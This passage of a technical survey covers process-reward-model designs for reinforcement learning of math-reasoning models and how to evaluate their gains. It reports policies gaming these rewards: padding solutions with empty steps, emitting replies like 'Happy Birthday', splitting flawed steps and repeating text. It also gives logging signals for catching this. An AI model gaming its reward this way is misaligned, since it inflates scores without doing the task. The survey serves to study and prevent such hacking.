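2. **Right answers with bad reasoning.** Read about 50 correct rollouts and mark those that reach the answer through an uncorrected mistake, and those that make a mistake and fix it. A PRM should give the first kind low scores and the second kind high ones. An ORM trained on answer correctness will probably approve both.
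3. **Padded and repeated solutions.** Restate the problem, repeat a correct step, add a needless check or paste in the whole solution twice. None of these should raise the score. Averaged step scores are especially easy to inflate: three more trivial steps at 0.98 would raise the 16/64 solution's average from 0.64 to 0.81. The lowest score stays at 0.05.
4. **Rewording.** Change the wording of a solution without changing its reasoning. Pan and colleagues note that small changes of this kind can shift a reward model's score substantially. The size of the shift gives an estimate of the noise in the scores.
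5. **Score spread within a group.** Calculate the standard deviation of the scores for each problem's eight rollouts and compare it with the shift from rewording. If the two are similar, GRPO will mostly amplify noise, and the reward model needs better labels or more training on the policy's own answers.
6. **A later checkpoint.** Repeat the first and third tests after a short trial run. If ranking accuracy has fallen or padding has begun to pay, label some of the new rollouts and retrain the reward model before continuing.

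## Combining reward-model scores with answer correctness

Once a reward model has passed its tests, the developer has to decide how much weight to give its scores relative to the answer checker's results. The scores can distinguish between rollouts that the checker grades the same, but they also let the policy increase its reward without getting more answers right. Two recent studies tested the simplest way of combining the two signals on a total of six small models, and it did worse than correctness alone on all six. Designs that cap the reward from the scores, or limit when the scores count, have mostly beaten correctness alone by about one to five points.

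### The weighted sum

The usual composite reward is a weighted average,

$$R = (1-\beta)\,c + \beta\,s,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $s$ is the reward model's score, from 0 to 1. (This $\beta$ is a mixing weight, not the KL coefficient of earlier formulas.) Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, describe this as the formula Zou and colleagues used, with the average step score as $s$.

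With a large $\beta$, a wrong answer can get a higher reward than a right one. At $\beta = 0.8$, a wrong answer that scores 0.8 gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while a right answer that scores 0.5 gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. The wrong answer gets the higher reward whenever its score exceeds the right answer's by more than $(1-\beta)/\beta$. This margin is 0.25 at $\beta = 0.8$ and 1 at $\beta = 0.5$. Scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, so right answers always get the higher reward when $\beta$ is below 0.5.

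The technical report on Qwen2.5-Math (2024), a family of mathematics models from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses a formula that guarantees this order whatever the scores are:

$$R = \sigma(\alpha\, r_m) + (c - 1).$$

Here $r_m$ is the reward model's raw output, which can be any number, $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A correct answer gets a reward between 0 and 1, and a wrong one gets a reward between −1 and 0. Even if the reward model scores a correct answer at −2 and a wrong answer at +4, the correct answer still gets the higher reward (0.27 versus −0.12).

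GRPO can penalize a right answer even when every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. If three right answers get 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and a wrong one gets −0.4, the average is 0.425. The right answer with 0.3 is below that average, so its advantage is −0.23 after dividing by the standard deviation, and training makes it less likely.

### What normalization does to the scores

The choice of $\beta$ matters much less when every rollout in a group has the same outcome. Suppose four rollouts are all correct and score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Their rewards differ from the group average by $0.1\beta$, 0, 0 and $-0.1\beta$, and the standard deviation is about $0.071\beta$. GRPO divides each difference by the standard deviation, so $\beta$ cancels and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 whether $\beta$ is 0.8 or 0.01.

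A score difference of 0.1, which may be entirely scoring error, therefore has a larger effect than correctness does when two of four rollouts are right (advantages of +1 and −1).

A small $\beta$ works as intended when a group contains both correct and wrong rollouts. If only the lowest-scoring of four rollouts is wrong and $\beta = 0.1$, the advantages are +0.59, +0.57, +0.57 and −1.73, so they depend almost entirely on correctness. But groups in which all rollouts are correct or all are wrong are common, as noted earlier.

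Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, derive this cancellation for agents that work in several steps with tools. If $w$ is the weight on the outcome and $S_i$ is the process reward that rollout $i$ has still to collect, the advantage in a group with one shared outcome is

$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \text{mean}(S)}{\text{std}(S) + \epsilon/(1-w)}.$$

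The weight appears only next to $\epsilon$, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Xu and colleagues count this as a benefit, because the policy keeps learning from groups that would otherwise give no signal. Their process rewards come from rules, such as whether a cited passage exists in the source, not from a trained model. They tested a 4-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Training on correctness alone gave 57.7%. Adding checks against human-annotated evidence raised this to 61.4%, rule-based checks that need no annotation to 60.2%, and a language model's judgement to 58.3%. Training on the annotated checks without correctness gave 47.3%, barely above the 46.8% before training. Full-size updates from process scores can therefore help, but the benefit was smallest when the scores came from a language model's judgement.

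A developer can preserve $\beta$'s effect on the size of the advantages by subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages in the all-correct group are then ±0.08 at $\beta = 0.8$ and ±0.01 at $\beta = 0.1$.

Normalizing the two rewards separately and then adding them gives the scores even more influence. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) lists a version of GRPO that does this with step scores. Suppose instead that each rollout gets one score, and that three right answers score 0.7 and a wrong one scores 0.8. Correctness gives advantages of +0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for the wrong one, while the scores give −0.58 and +1.73. The sums are all zero, so a scoring error of 0.1 leaves the model with nothing to learn from these four answers.

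### Padding, and two ways to limit it

By October 2024, reward models had worked well for choosing among finished answers, but nobody had established whether they improved training that already rewarded correctness. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* by running PPO on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, without fine-tuning it further first.

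An outcome reward model (ORM) and a process reward model (PRM) were trained on 16 sampled solutions per problem, using problems that had both correct and incorrect solutions. The PRM used hard Monte Carlo labels, computed from eight continuations per step. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer received a reward of 5, and the reward model's scores were added with a weight of 1. Each batch had 1,024 questions with eight rollouts each, and training lasted up to five epochs.

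| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.90% |
| Correctness only | 30.58% |
| Correctness + ORM | 30.57% |
| Correctness + PRM, after one epoch | 11.16% |
| Correctness + normalized PRM scores, after two epochs | 29.66% |
| Correctness + normalized PRM scores, after five epochs | 12.36% |
| Correctness + PRM with Clip | 30.30% |
| Correctness + PRM with Delta | 30.68% |
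| Correctness + PRM with Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The ORM changed almost nothing. Gao and colleagues suggest that an estimate of correctness is redundant when the true value is available.

The process reward model (PRM) seriously harmed training because the reward included its score for every step, so the total could grow without limit. The policy learned to add steps, since six empty steps scored at 0.95 each earned more than a correct answer. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote headings such as "Understand pattern" (0.98) and "Solve" (0.93), then single words and an emoji, for a total reward of 146.42.

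Gao and colleagues proposed two changes to the step scores. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ and removes anything positive:

$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0).$$

With $\eta = 0.8$, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0, and a step that scores 0.05 gets −0.75. Adding steps therefore can't increase the sum of these rewards, and the policy can increase it only by avoiding low-scoring steps.

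Delta instead replaces each score with its difference from the next one. For a solution with $K$ steps,

$$r'_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & k < K-1 \\ r_{K-1} & k = K-1 \\ 0 & k = K. \end{cases}$$

PPO credits a step with its return, the total reward from that step to the end. Under Delta, everything in this total cancels except one term:

$$(r_k - r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} - r_{k+2}) + \dots + r_{K-1} = r_k.$$

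Each step before the last therefore receives its own score plus the correctness reward, however many steps follow. The last step receives only the correctness reward.

The 16/64 solution has step scores of 0.98, 0.05 and 0.90. Plain addition gives returns of 1.93, 0.95 and 0.90, so the invalid cancellation gets 0.95 largely because a well-scored step follows it. Delta gives 0.98, 0.05 and 0. Three more trivial steps at 0.98 would raise the plain total from 1.93 to 4.87, but the Delta total would stay at 0.98. Applying Clip and then Delta gives returns of 0, −0.75 and 0, which penalizes only the invalid step.

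Two simpler remedies, a fixed penalty per step and a reward normalized by length, were less reliable. With either one, a solution artificially padded with repeated text could still receive a higher reward than the original.

The best result, 31.44%, means solving only 43 more problems out of 5,000 than with correctness alone. There is stronger evidence that bounding the total reward stopped the collapse. Gao and colleagues also used Clip and Delta together on five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six models, the combination beat correctness alone on nearly every measure, but strong models had little left to gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, already trained with reinforcement learning, went from 83.30% to 83.38% on MATH.

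### Crediting the weakest step

Cheng and colleagues see the addition of step scores as the main cause of the trouble. When developers use a PRM to choose among finished answers, they often judge each answer by its lowest step score. Training on the sum pursues a different goal. Their method, PURE, credits a step with the lowest score from that step onward, and gives no credit or blame to steps after the worst one:

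$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w, \end{cases}$$

where $w$ is the position of the worst step. The PRM in PURE can give negative scores. If three steps score 0.9, −0.8 and 0.7, the summed returns are 0.8, −0.1 and 0.7, and two of the three steps look good. The minimum gives −0.8, −0.8 and 0. The first step shares the blame because it led to the mistake.

Existing software can apply this rule without changes to how it adds rewards. PURE multiplies each score by a weight,

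$$r_i^* = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-r_j/T)}\; r_i,$$

so at a low temperature ($T = 0.1$ in the experiments) the worst step gets nearly all the weight. The sum then approximates the minimum.

In one real run, a wrong solution had three planning steps followed by six calculation steps. With summation, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while every calculation step had a negative return. A policy trained on these returns learns to write plans without solving problems. With the new rule, at a temperature of 1, all nine returns were negative, and the lowest was at the first wrong step.

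Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human-labelled PRM800K dataset and used it on about 8,000 MATH problems. They compared an answer checker alone, the PRM alone, and the PRM on every problem plus the checker on a random tenth. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for the best checkpoint.

| Starting model | Before | Checker only | PRM only | PRM + checker on 10% |
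|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The largest gain over the checker, five points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, comes almost entirely from AMC23, where the model trained with the combined reward solved 33 of 40 problems and the checker-only model solved 24. Their averages on the other four benchmarks differ by only 0.6 points. The gains for the other two base models are more even across benchmarks, at about 3.5 points without AMC23. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) note in the project's first release that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with reinforcement learning without SFT first, so its results may not carry over to a fine-tuned checkpoint.

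The effect on stability was clearer. With summed credit, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, even when the checker covered a tenth of the problems, and by step 80 average accuracy was about 30%, well below the starting model. With minimum credit, the PRM-only run lasted until about step 270, when the policy began to give empty replies or lines such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday." A PRM that reads from left to right scores such a line as a harmless first step because the score cannot depend on whether more steps follow. Every PRM-only run eventually failed this way. Adding the checker on a tenth of the problems prevented this failure, and training continued for 500 steps.

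A different way to remove the reward for padding is to train the PRM so that its step scores combine into the probability of success. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, call this conditional reward modelling. Their model estimates $h_t$, the chance that step $t$ makes the first fatal mistake, given that the earlier steps were sound. The chance that the whole solution is right is the product of $(1 - h_t)$ over all steps. The reward for a step is

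$$r_t = \log(1 - h_t),$$

so the rewards add up to the logarithm of that chance.

If $h$ is 0.02, 0.60 and 0.10 for three steps, the rewards are −0.02, −0.92 and −0.11, and the chance of success is 0.98 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.35. As with Clip, no step can have a reward above 0, so padding a solution with extra steps cannot raise the total. The developer has to choose Clip's threshold, but the scale of these rewards follows from the meaning of the scores.

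Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with these rewards and no answer checker, and it averaged 48.5% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.7% using a checker alone and 36.9% using an ordinary PRM. Adding the checker to the conditional rewards raised the average to 49.7%. Their PURE run without a checker averaged 42.2%, slightly below the checker alone, so it did not reproduce PURE's small advantage in that setting.

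Conditional reward modelling is trained on the assumption that a solution with a right answer contains no fatal mistake. The model therefore learns to give a high score to the invalid digit cancellation in the 16/64 example, as an ORM would.

### Letting correctness decide when scores count

The methods described so far change the size of the process reward. Several later designs use correctness to decide which rollouts, or parts of rollouts, the PRM can affect.

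*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the PRM to choose which rollouts to train on and bases the reward on correctness alone. Its method, PROF, samples more rollouts than it needs, for example 16 to train on eight. It keeps correct and incorrect rollouts in numbers as equal as possible, because an even split gives GRPO the strongest contrast. Among the correct rollouts, it keeps those with the highest average step scores, after a penalty for solutions with only one step or too many. One version, PROF-POS, picks the incorrect rollouts at random, while another, PROF-BOTH, uses the PRM to choose them too.

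The abstract of the PROF-BOTH paper describes keeping incorrect rollouts with low step scores, but the printed formula, read literally, keeps incorrect rollouts with high step scores. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the sign of its ranking.

The filter is useful but imprecise. In 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the language model Claude flagged flawed reasoning in 26% of the correct answers. Dropping the half of these correct answers with the lowest PRM scores removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% expected from dropping half at random. About 18% of the remaining answers still had flawed reasoning. Claude also flagged flaws in 6% of the correct answers from the model trained with PROF and 8% of those from the model trained with ordinary GRPO.

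Liu and colleagues use the PRM only to find the first mistake in an incorrect rollout, the task that ProcessBench tests. They treat the first step that scores below 0.8 as the mistake. A correct rollout earns a reward of 1. In an incorrect rollout, tokens before the first mistake get 0.5 and the rest get 0. They then subtract the group average but do not divide by the standard deviation.

Suppose one of four rollouts is right and earns a reward of 1, and the first 40% of each wrong rollout is sound. If the sound part earns 0.5 and the rest earns 0, each wrong rollout averages 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the group averages (1 + 3 × 0.2)/4 = 0.4. The right rollout then gets an advantage of +0.6, the sound openings get +0.1, and the text after each mistake gets −0.4. If all four rollouts are wrong, the group averages 0.2, so the openings get +0.3 and the rest gets −0.2. Ordinary GRPO would give all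 four wrong rollouts an advantage of 0, so the model would learn nothing from them.

If three rollouts are correct and one is wrong, the group average is 0.8 and the sound opening gets −0.3. Liu and colleagues found that raising such negative values to zero worked better for stronger models.

They justify saving the openings by noting that 88% of 3,000 wrong rollouts had at least one sound step before the first mistake. They also sampled 32 solutions to each of the 30 AIME25 problems. On eight problems where all 32 solutions were wrong, continuing from one of the sound openings produced a right answer. This comparison favors the openings, because each one got 32 continuations, so a problem could get up to 1,024 further attempts.

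The policy learned to exploit this reward too. It had to label its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and it learned to split a large flawed step into many small ones, which put more text before the first mistake. Liu and colleagues reduced this by not rewarding the last part of each opening, a stretch as long as the problem statement. Small steps added just before the mistake then earn nothing.

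Both papers compared their designs with correctness alone and with a weighted mixture. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks for the first three models and on eight for the others.

| Starting model | Correctness only | Mixture | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | PROF-POS 40.2%, PROF-BOTH 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | PROF-POS 50.6%, PROF-BOTH 51.7% |
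| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6% | 15.7% | PROF-POS 25.4%, PROF-BOTH 22.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | Sound openings 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | Sound openings 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | Sound openings 44.8% |

The combined reward performed worse than correctness alone on every model. Ye and colleagues took the weight of 0.8 from Zou and colleagues' tests, but describe adding the weighted score to the outcome reward. If the outcome reward kept its full size, a wrong answer could never receive a higher total reward than a right one, so misranked answers would not explain the worse results. The policy's entropy fell quickly towards zero and its answers grew longer and more repetitive, which suggests that training was pushing the policy towards higher average step scores.

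The mixture did worst on the Llama model, whose writing differs most from the text the Qwen-based PRM was trained on. PROF-BOTH also scored below correctness alone on that model, but PROF-POS did not. A developer whose PRM comes from a different model family than the model being trained should probably use its scores as little as possible.

PROF needs more compute than plain GRPO because it samples extra rollouts and scores them all. When Ye and colleagues increased GRPO's compute to match, PROF still led by almost 2%. Finding the first mistake made each training step take only about 1.1 times as long. It also raised the share of AIME problems solved at least once in 128 tries from 53.3% to 59.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base, so the better first-attempt accuracy did not come with less variety.

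*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) restricts the PRM further, using its scores as the reward only when every rollout in a group is wrong. Groups with both right and wrong rollouts are trained with ordinary GRPO, and groups with only right rollouts get no update from the reward. All-wrong groups are common on hard problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct produced no right rollout for 46% of MATH problems before training, and for 40% after an epoch of GRPO.

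In an all-wrong group, VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, then normalizes these sums over every step in the group. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the policy gains nothing from a habit that adds the same amount to every sum for a problem, or multiplies them all by the same positive factor. The proof does not cover padding rollouts with extra steps, which changes the sums in some rollouts more than in others. Suppose one wrong rollout has three steps and another has six, all scoring 0.8. The first step has a sum of 2.4 in the short rollout and 4.8 in the long one, and the average over all nine steps is 2.4. The long rollout's first step gets a positive advantage only because more steps follow it. Applying Clip to the scores before summing them would remove this incentive, but Agrawal and colleagues did not report trying it.

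Agrawal and colleagues report average gains over GRPO of about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These are averages of relative changes, so a rise from 6.67% to 10% on AIME counts as a 50% gain. The average score over six benchmarks rose by 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model (from 24.8% to 27.8%) and by 1.6 points for the larger one (from 42.0% to 43.6%).

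For the smaller model, most of the benefit over earlier uses of a PRM comes from the gate:

| Reward for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness only, standard GRPO | 24.8% |
| Correctness only, Dr. GRPO (a corrected version) | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, in every group | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, in all-wrong groups only | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step-by-step credit, in every group | 21.7% |
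| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Earlier work had used the product of PRM scores as a reward for the whole solution. Switching the PRM off in groups with a right answer raised this method's average by about 17 points, and VeriGate's finer credit added another point. VeriGate beat Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, by only about a point.

These papers do not compare their designs with one another, and most of their runs start from base or general instruction-tuned models. The best choice for a fine-tuned checkpoint probably depends on how many groups of answers the developer found to be all right, all wrong or mixed before training. VeriGate or the reward for sound openings suits a checkpoint with many all-wrong groups, while PROF needs groups with several right answers to choose from.

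### Signs of reward hacking during a run

A PRM can still be exploited under any of these designs, so the developer has to monitor the run. The most important step is to log correctness and the reward model's score separately, because their combined total can rise when only the score is improving. Logging both is also important in runs that train on the score alone. Cheng and colleagues logged the checker's results in their PRM-only runs without training on them, which let them see correctness fall sharply at step 270 while the process reward rose.

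| What to log | Warning sign | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward and held-out accuracy | Reward rises while accuracy stays flat or falls | Zhang and colleagues' runs with an ordinary PRM |
| Scores of wrong rollouts | More wrong rollouts get high scores | Agrawal and colleagues' runs on a PRM score alone |
| Number of steps | A steep rise, or a fall to one or none | Gao and colleagues' padding, PURE's empty replies |
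| Answer length, and how often answers hit the limit | Growth without better accuracy | Ye and colleagues' mixture |
| Repetition, separately for right and wrong rollouts | Repetitive text among right answers | PURE with doubled process rewards |
| Entropy | A quick fall towards zero | Ye and colleagues' mixture |

Successful reinforcement learning often lengthens the reasoning, so longer answers are not a problem in themselves. They are suspect when held-out accuracy stops improving or the extra text repeats itself. Cheng and colleagues measure repetition by comparing the text that follows each position in an answer with the text that follows every other position, and recording the length of the matches. Zhang and colleagues use a score from 0 to 1 based on repeated short word sequences. This score came close to 1 under ordinary PRM training.

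Counting repetition separately for right answers matters because a checker rewards a right answer even if it repeats itself. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards, wrong answers were long and repetitive for hundreds of steps without harm. At step 361, right answers began to repeat too, and by step 365 training had collapsed. Giving repetitive right answers no reward did not help much, because the policy shifted to kinds of repetition that the measure missed. An evaluation every 50 steps would probably have come too late, so measures that take little compute, such as length and repetition, need checking at every step.

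A second reward model that isn't used in training can show whether higher scores reflect better reasoning. Agrawal and colleagues trained one policy on the product of a Qwen PRM's scores and another with VeriGate, then scored both with the Qwen PRM and a PRM from Math-Shepherd. On hard problems, the first policy scored 0.51 with the Qwen PRM but only 0.03 with the Math-Shepherd PRM, while VeriGate's policy scored 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. This is evidence that VeriGate's policy exploited the Qwen PRM less, but not that it solved problems better, since both policies were right less than 2% of the time.

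### What to do when the signs appear

The quickest remedy is to stop training and return to a checkpoint from before correctness and score diverged. Frequent checkpoints reduce how much training is lost. Restarting with the same reward will probably lead to the same exploit, so the developer should also cap the total, count the PRM in fewer groups, or add reference answers for some problems. In PURE, adding them for a tenth of the problems was enough.

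A stronger KL penalty slows the policy's drift, but it cannot compensate for an unbounded reward. Gao and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1, more than twice the 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and their PRM run still failed. At that strength, 140 extra points of reward outweigh a total log ratio of up to 1,400. Over 1,000 tokens, the policy could make each token four times as likely as the reference model does. A much larger coefficient would also limit real improvement.

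The developer can also retrain the reward model on new rollouts, including the exploits. The iterative procedure in *DeepSeekMath* does this between rounds, and PRIME, another method, updates its reward model throughout training. Cheng and colleagues recommend retraining but did not test it. More examples may not prevent the empty replies they reported if the PRM has to score a step without access to what follows. In that case, a rule that gives no reward to an answer without a solution is simpler. After any retraining, the developer should repeat the padding and rewording tests before resuming.

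## Measuring whether a gain is real

Most of the gains in the previous section are one to five points. A gain of that size can come from lucky sampling, different evaluation settings or the model having memorized test questions, rather than from a better reward, so a fair comparison of reward sources has to rule out all three.

### Sampling error

If a model answers $N$ questions once each with accuracy $p$, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance error) is

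$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

On a 30-question AIME, a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of 9.1 points, or nearly three questions. On MATH500, a model with 85% accuracy has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the errors of two models are independent, the gap between their scores has to exceed about 25 points on AIME, or 4.4 on MATH500, to be significant at the usual 5% level.

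Researchers often sample many answers to each question and average the results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the error that this removes from the error that it leaves. If $p_i$ is the model's chance of solving question $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average chance, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \text{Var}(p_i) + \text{mean}\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right].$$

The first term on the right comes from the choice of questions and the second from the sampling of answers. Averaging over several answers per question reduces only the second term.

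Suppose a model always solves 10 of the 30 AIME questions, never solves another 10, and solves each of the other 10 half the time. Its score on these questions varies from one pass to the next with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Averaging 32 answers per question cuts that to 0.9 points. But when the score is used to estimate the model's ability on AIME-style problems in general, its standard error falls only from 9.1 to 7.5 points, because another 30 questions might have been easier or harder.

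Comparing two models question by question removes much of the remaining error, since both answer the same hard questions. If a second model solves the middle ten questions 60% of the time, it scores 3.3 points higher than the first. With 32 answers per question, the standard error of that gain is 1.6 points with pairing and about 11 points without it. Wang also reports that, on the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

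### Differences between training runs

Two training runs of the same recipe produce different models because the random seed determines choices such as the order of the problems, and better evaluation cannot remove this variation. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares a new method with GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base. On AIME24, with 32 answers per question, the gain was 1.15 points with one seed and 7.92 with another. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), a variant of GRPO beat the original at pass@1 on AIME with only one of three seeds, the one used in the paper's main experiment. Its advantage at pass@256 appeared with all three.

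To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of $\delta$ points at the 5% level, a researcher needs roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs per method, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), $\sigma$ was only about 0.5 points on an average of six benchmarks, and a gain of about two points appeared with all three seeds. For one small model in the *Margin-Guided* experiments, $\sigma$ was 2.7 points, so detecting a two-point gain would take about 29 runs per method.

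*DyJR* (2026) points out that choosing the best checkpoint by its benchmark score adds another error. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Several results in earlier sections come from the best checkpoint or the best of several runs. Comparisons between these results are more reliable than the scores themselves, provided each method had the same number of checkpoints or runs to choose from.

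### How published gains changed on retesting

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated nine models with 20 seeds each and found that AIME24 scores varied by up to 15 points between seeds. Varying the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, also changed scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computing cluster changed them by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds.

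Evaluation settings can reverse a result. Verma describes a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 16.7 points higher than its starting model when it always chose the most likely token, but 23.6 points lower with its thinking mode on.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under standard conditions. One group of models is especially relevant here because their reinforcement learning started from a fine-tuned checkpoint, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The table gives some of the averages, with the standard deviation between passes.

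| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and two other benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain when they retested the models. They concluded that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly across benchmarks.

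They may have been too strict in counting STILL-3 as showing no significant improvement. Each AIME figure is an average over ten passes, so its standard error is about a third of the standard deviation shown. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME24 is therefore 2.6 standard errors. The gain is only 1.7 points on AIME25, however, so the improvement may be specific to the older questions.

### Memorized questions

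A model may do better on older questions because it saw them in pre-training. To test for this, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and measured how often they reproduced the rest exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
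| AIME24 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH500 problems when given only 60% of each problem's text. Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorization in Qwen3. Many of the reward comparisons in the previous section used models from these two families and tested them partly on MATH500.

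### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed how misleading this combination of model and benchmark can be. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and several rewards, some of which carried no useful information. Its accuracy on MATH500 started at 49.4% and rose as follows:

| Reward | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 points |
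| Answers that match a known wrong label | +24.1 points |
| A coin flip | +21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 points |

The uninformative rewards almost never helped Llama or OLMo models. They also helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B much less on AIME25, where its score changed by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Part of the gain comes from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for their starting models than official or standardized evaluations did. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. The coin-flip model's final score of 70.8% is only 6.5 points higher, although the two scores come from different evaluation settings. Much of the apparent learning may be the model adapting to the answer format.

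Researchers disagree about what causes the rest of the gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute it to the cap that GRPO places on changes to a token's probability. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, and the cap counteracts moves of more than about 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so only the lower limit has an effect and the probability tends to rise. Random rewards can therefore strengthen behaviors the model already has. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes out its reasoning as computer code, which is associated with higher accuracy. The share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90%.

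Wu and colleagues accept that the cap has this effect, but argue that it mainly helps the model retrieve memorized answers. They trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems, where correct rewards gave steady improvement and random rewards did not. This result fits their explanation but does not prove it, because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more ways than being new. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists a third explanation, the strength of the starting model, and treats the question as open.

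If Qwen2.5-Math scores higher on MATH500 after reinforcement learning than before it, that is weak evidence that the reward is informative. A difference in score between models trained with two different rewards is better evidence, because both models could draw on the same memorized material and existing behaviors. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends adding a run with a spurious reward as a control.

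### Which models learn from imperfect rewards

Learned reward models are more accurate than random rewards but still make errors, so it matters how much error a policy can tolerate. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of answers corrupted, most models improved about as much as with clean answers. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70%. Llama models did worse in those subjects once 50% of answers were corrupted, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

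Rewards that used no reference answer were riskier. Rewarding a model's confidence in its own answers eventually caused a collapse in every setting. Rewarding agreement with the majority of its answers produced lasting gains only for the mathematics-specialized Qwen models.

A slow rise in training reward was one sign that a model had learned. When Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to come within 1% of its highest reward and gained 29.7 points on MATH500. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points, which suggests that it had mostly memorized the eight answers. Memorized test questions could explain some of Qwen's gain, but it also gained 10.5 points on a set of hard science questions.

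For the second sign, another language model judged whether the written reasoning supported the answer. Llama's reasoning often didn't support its correct answers, even though its solutions were more varied than Qwen's. This qualifies the earlier case for a diverse SFT checkpoint, because variety is only useful if the solutions are sound.

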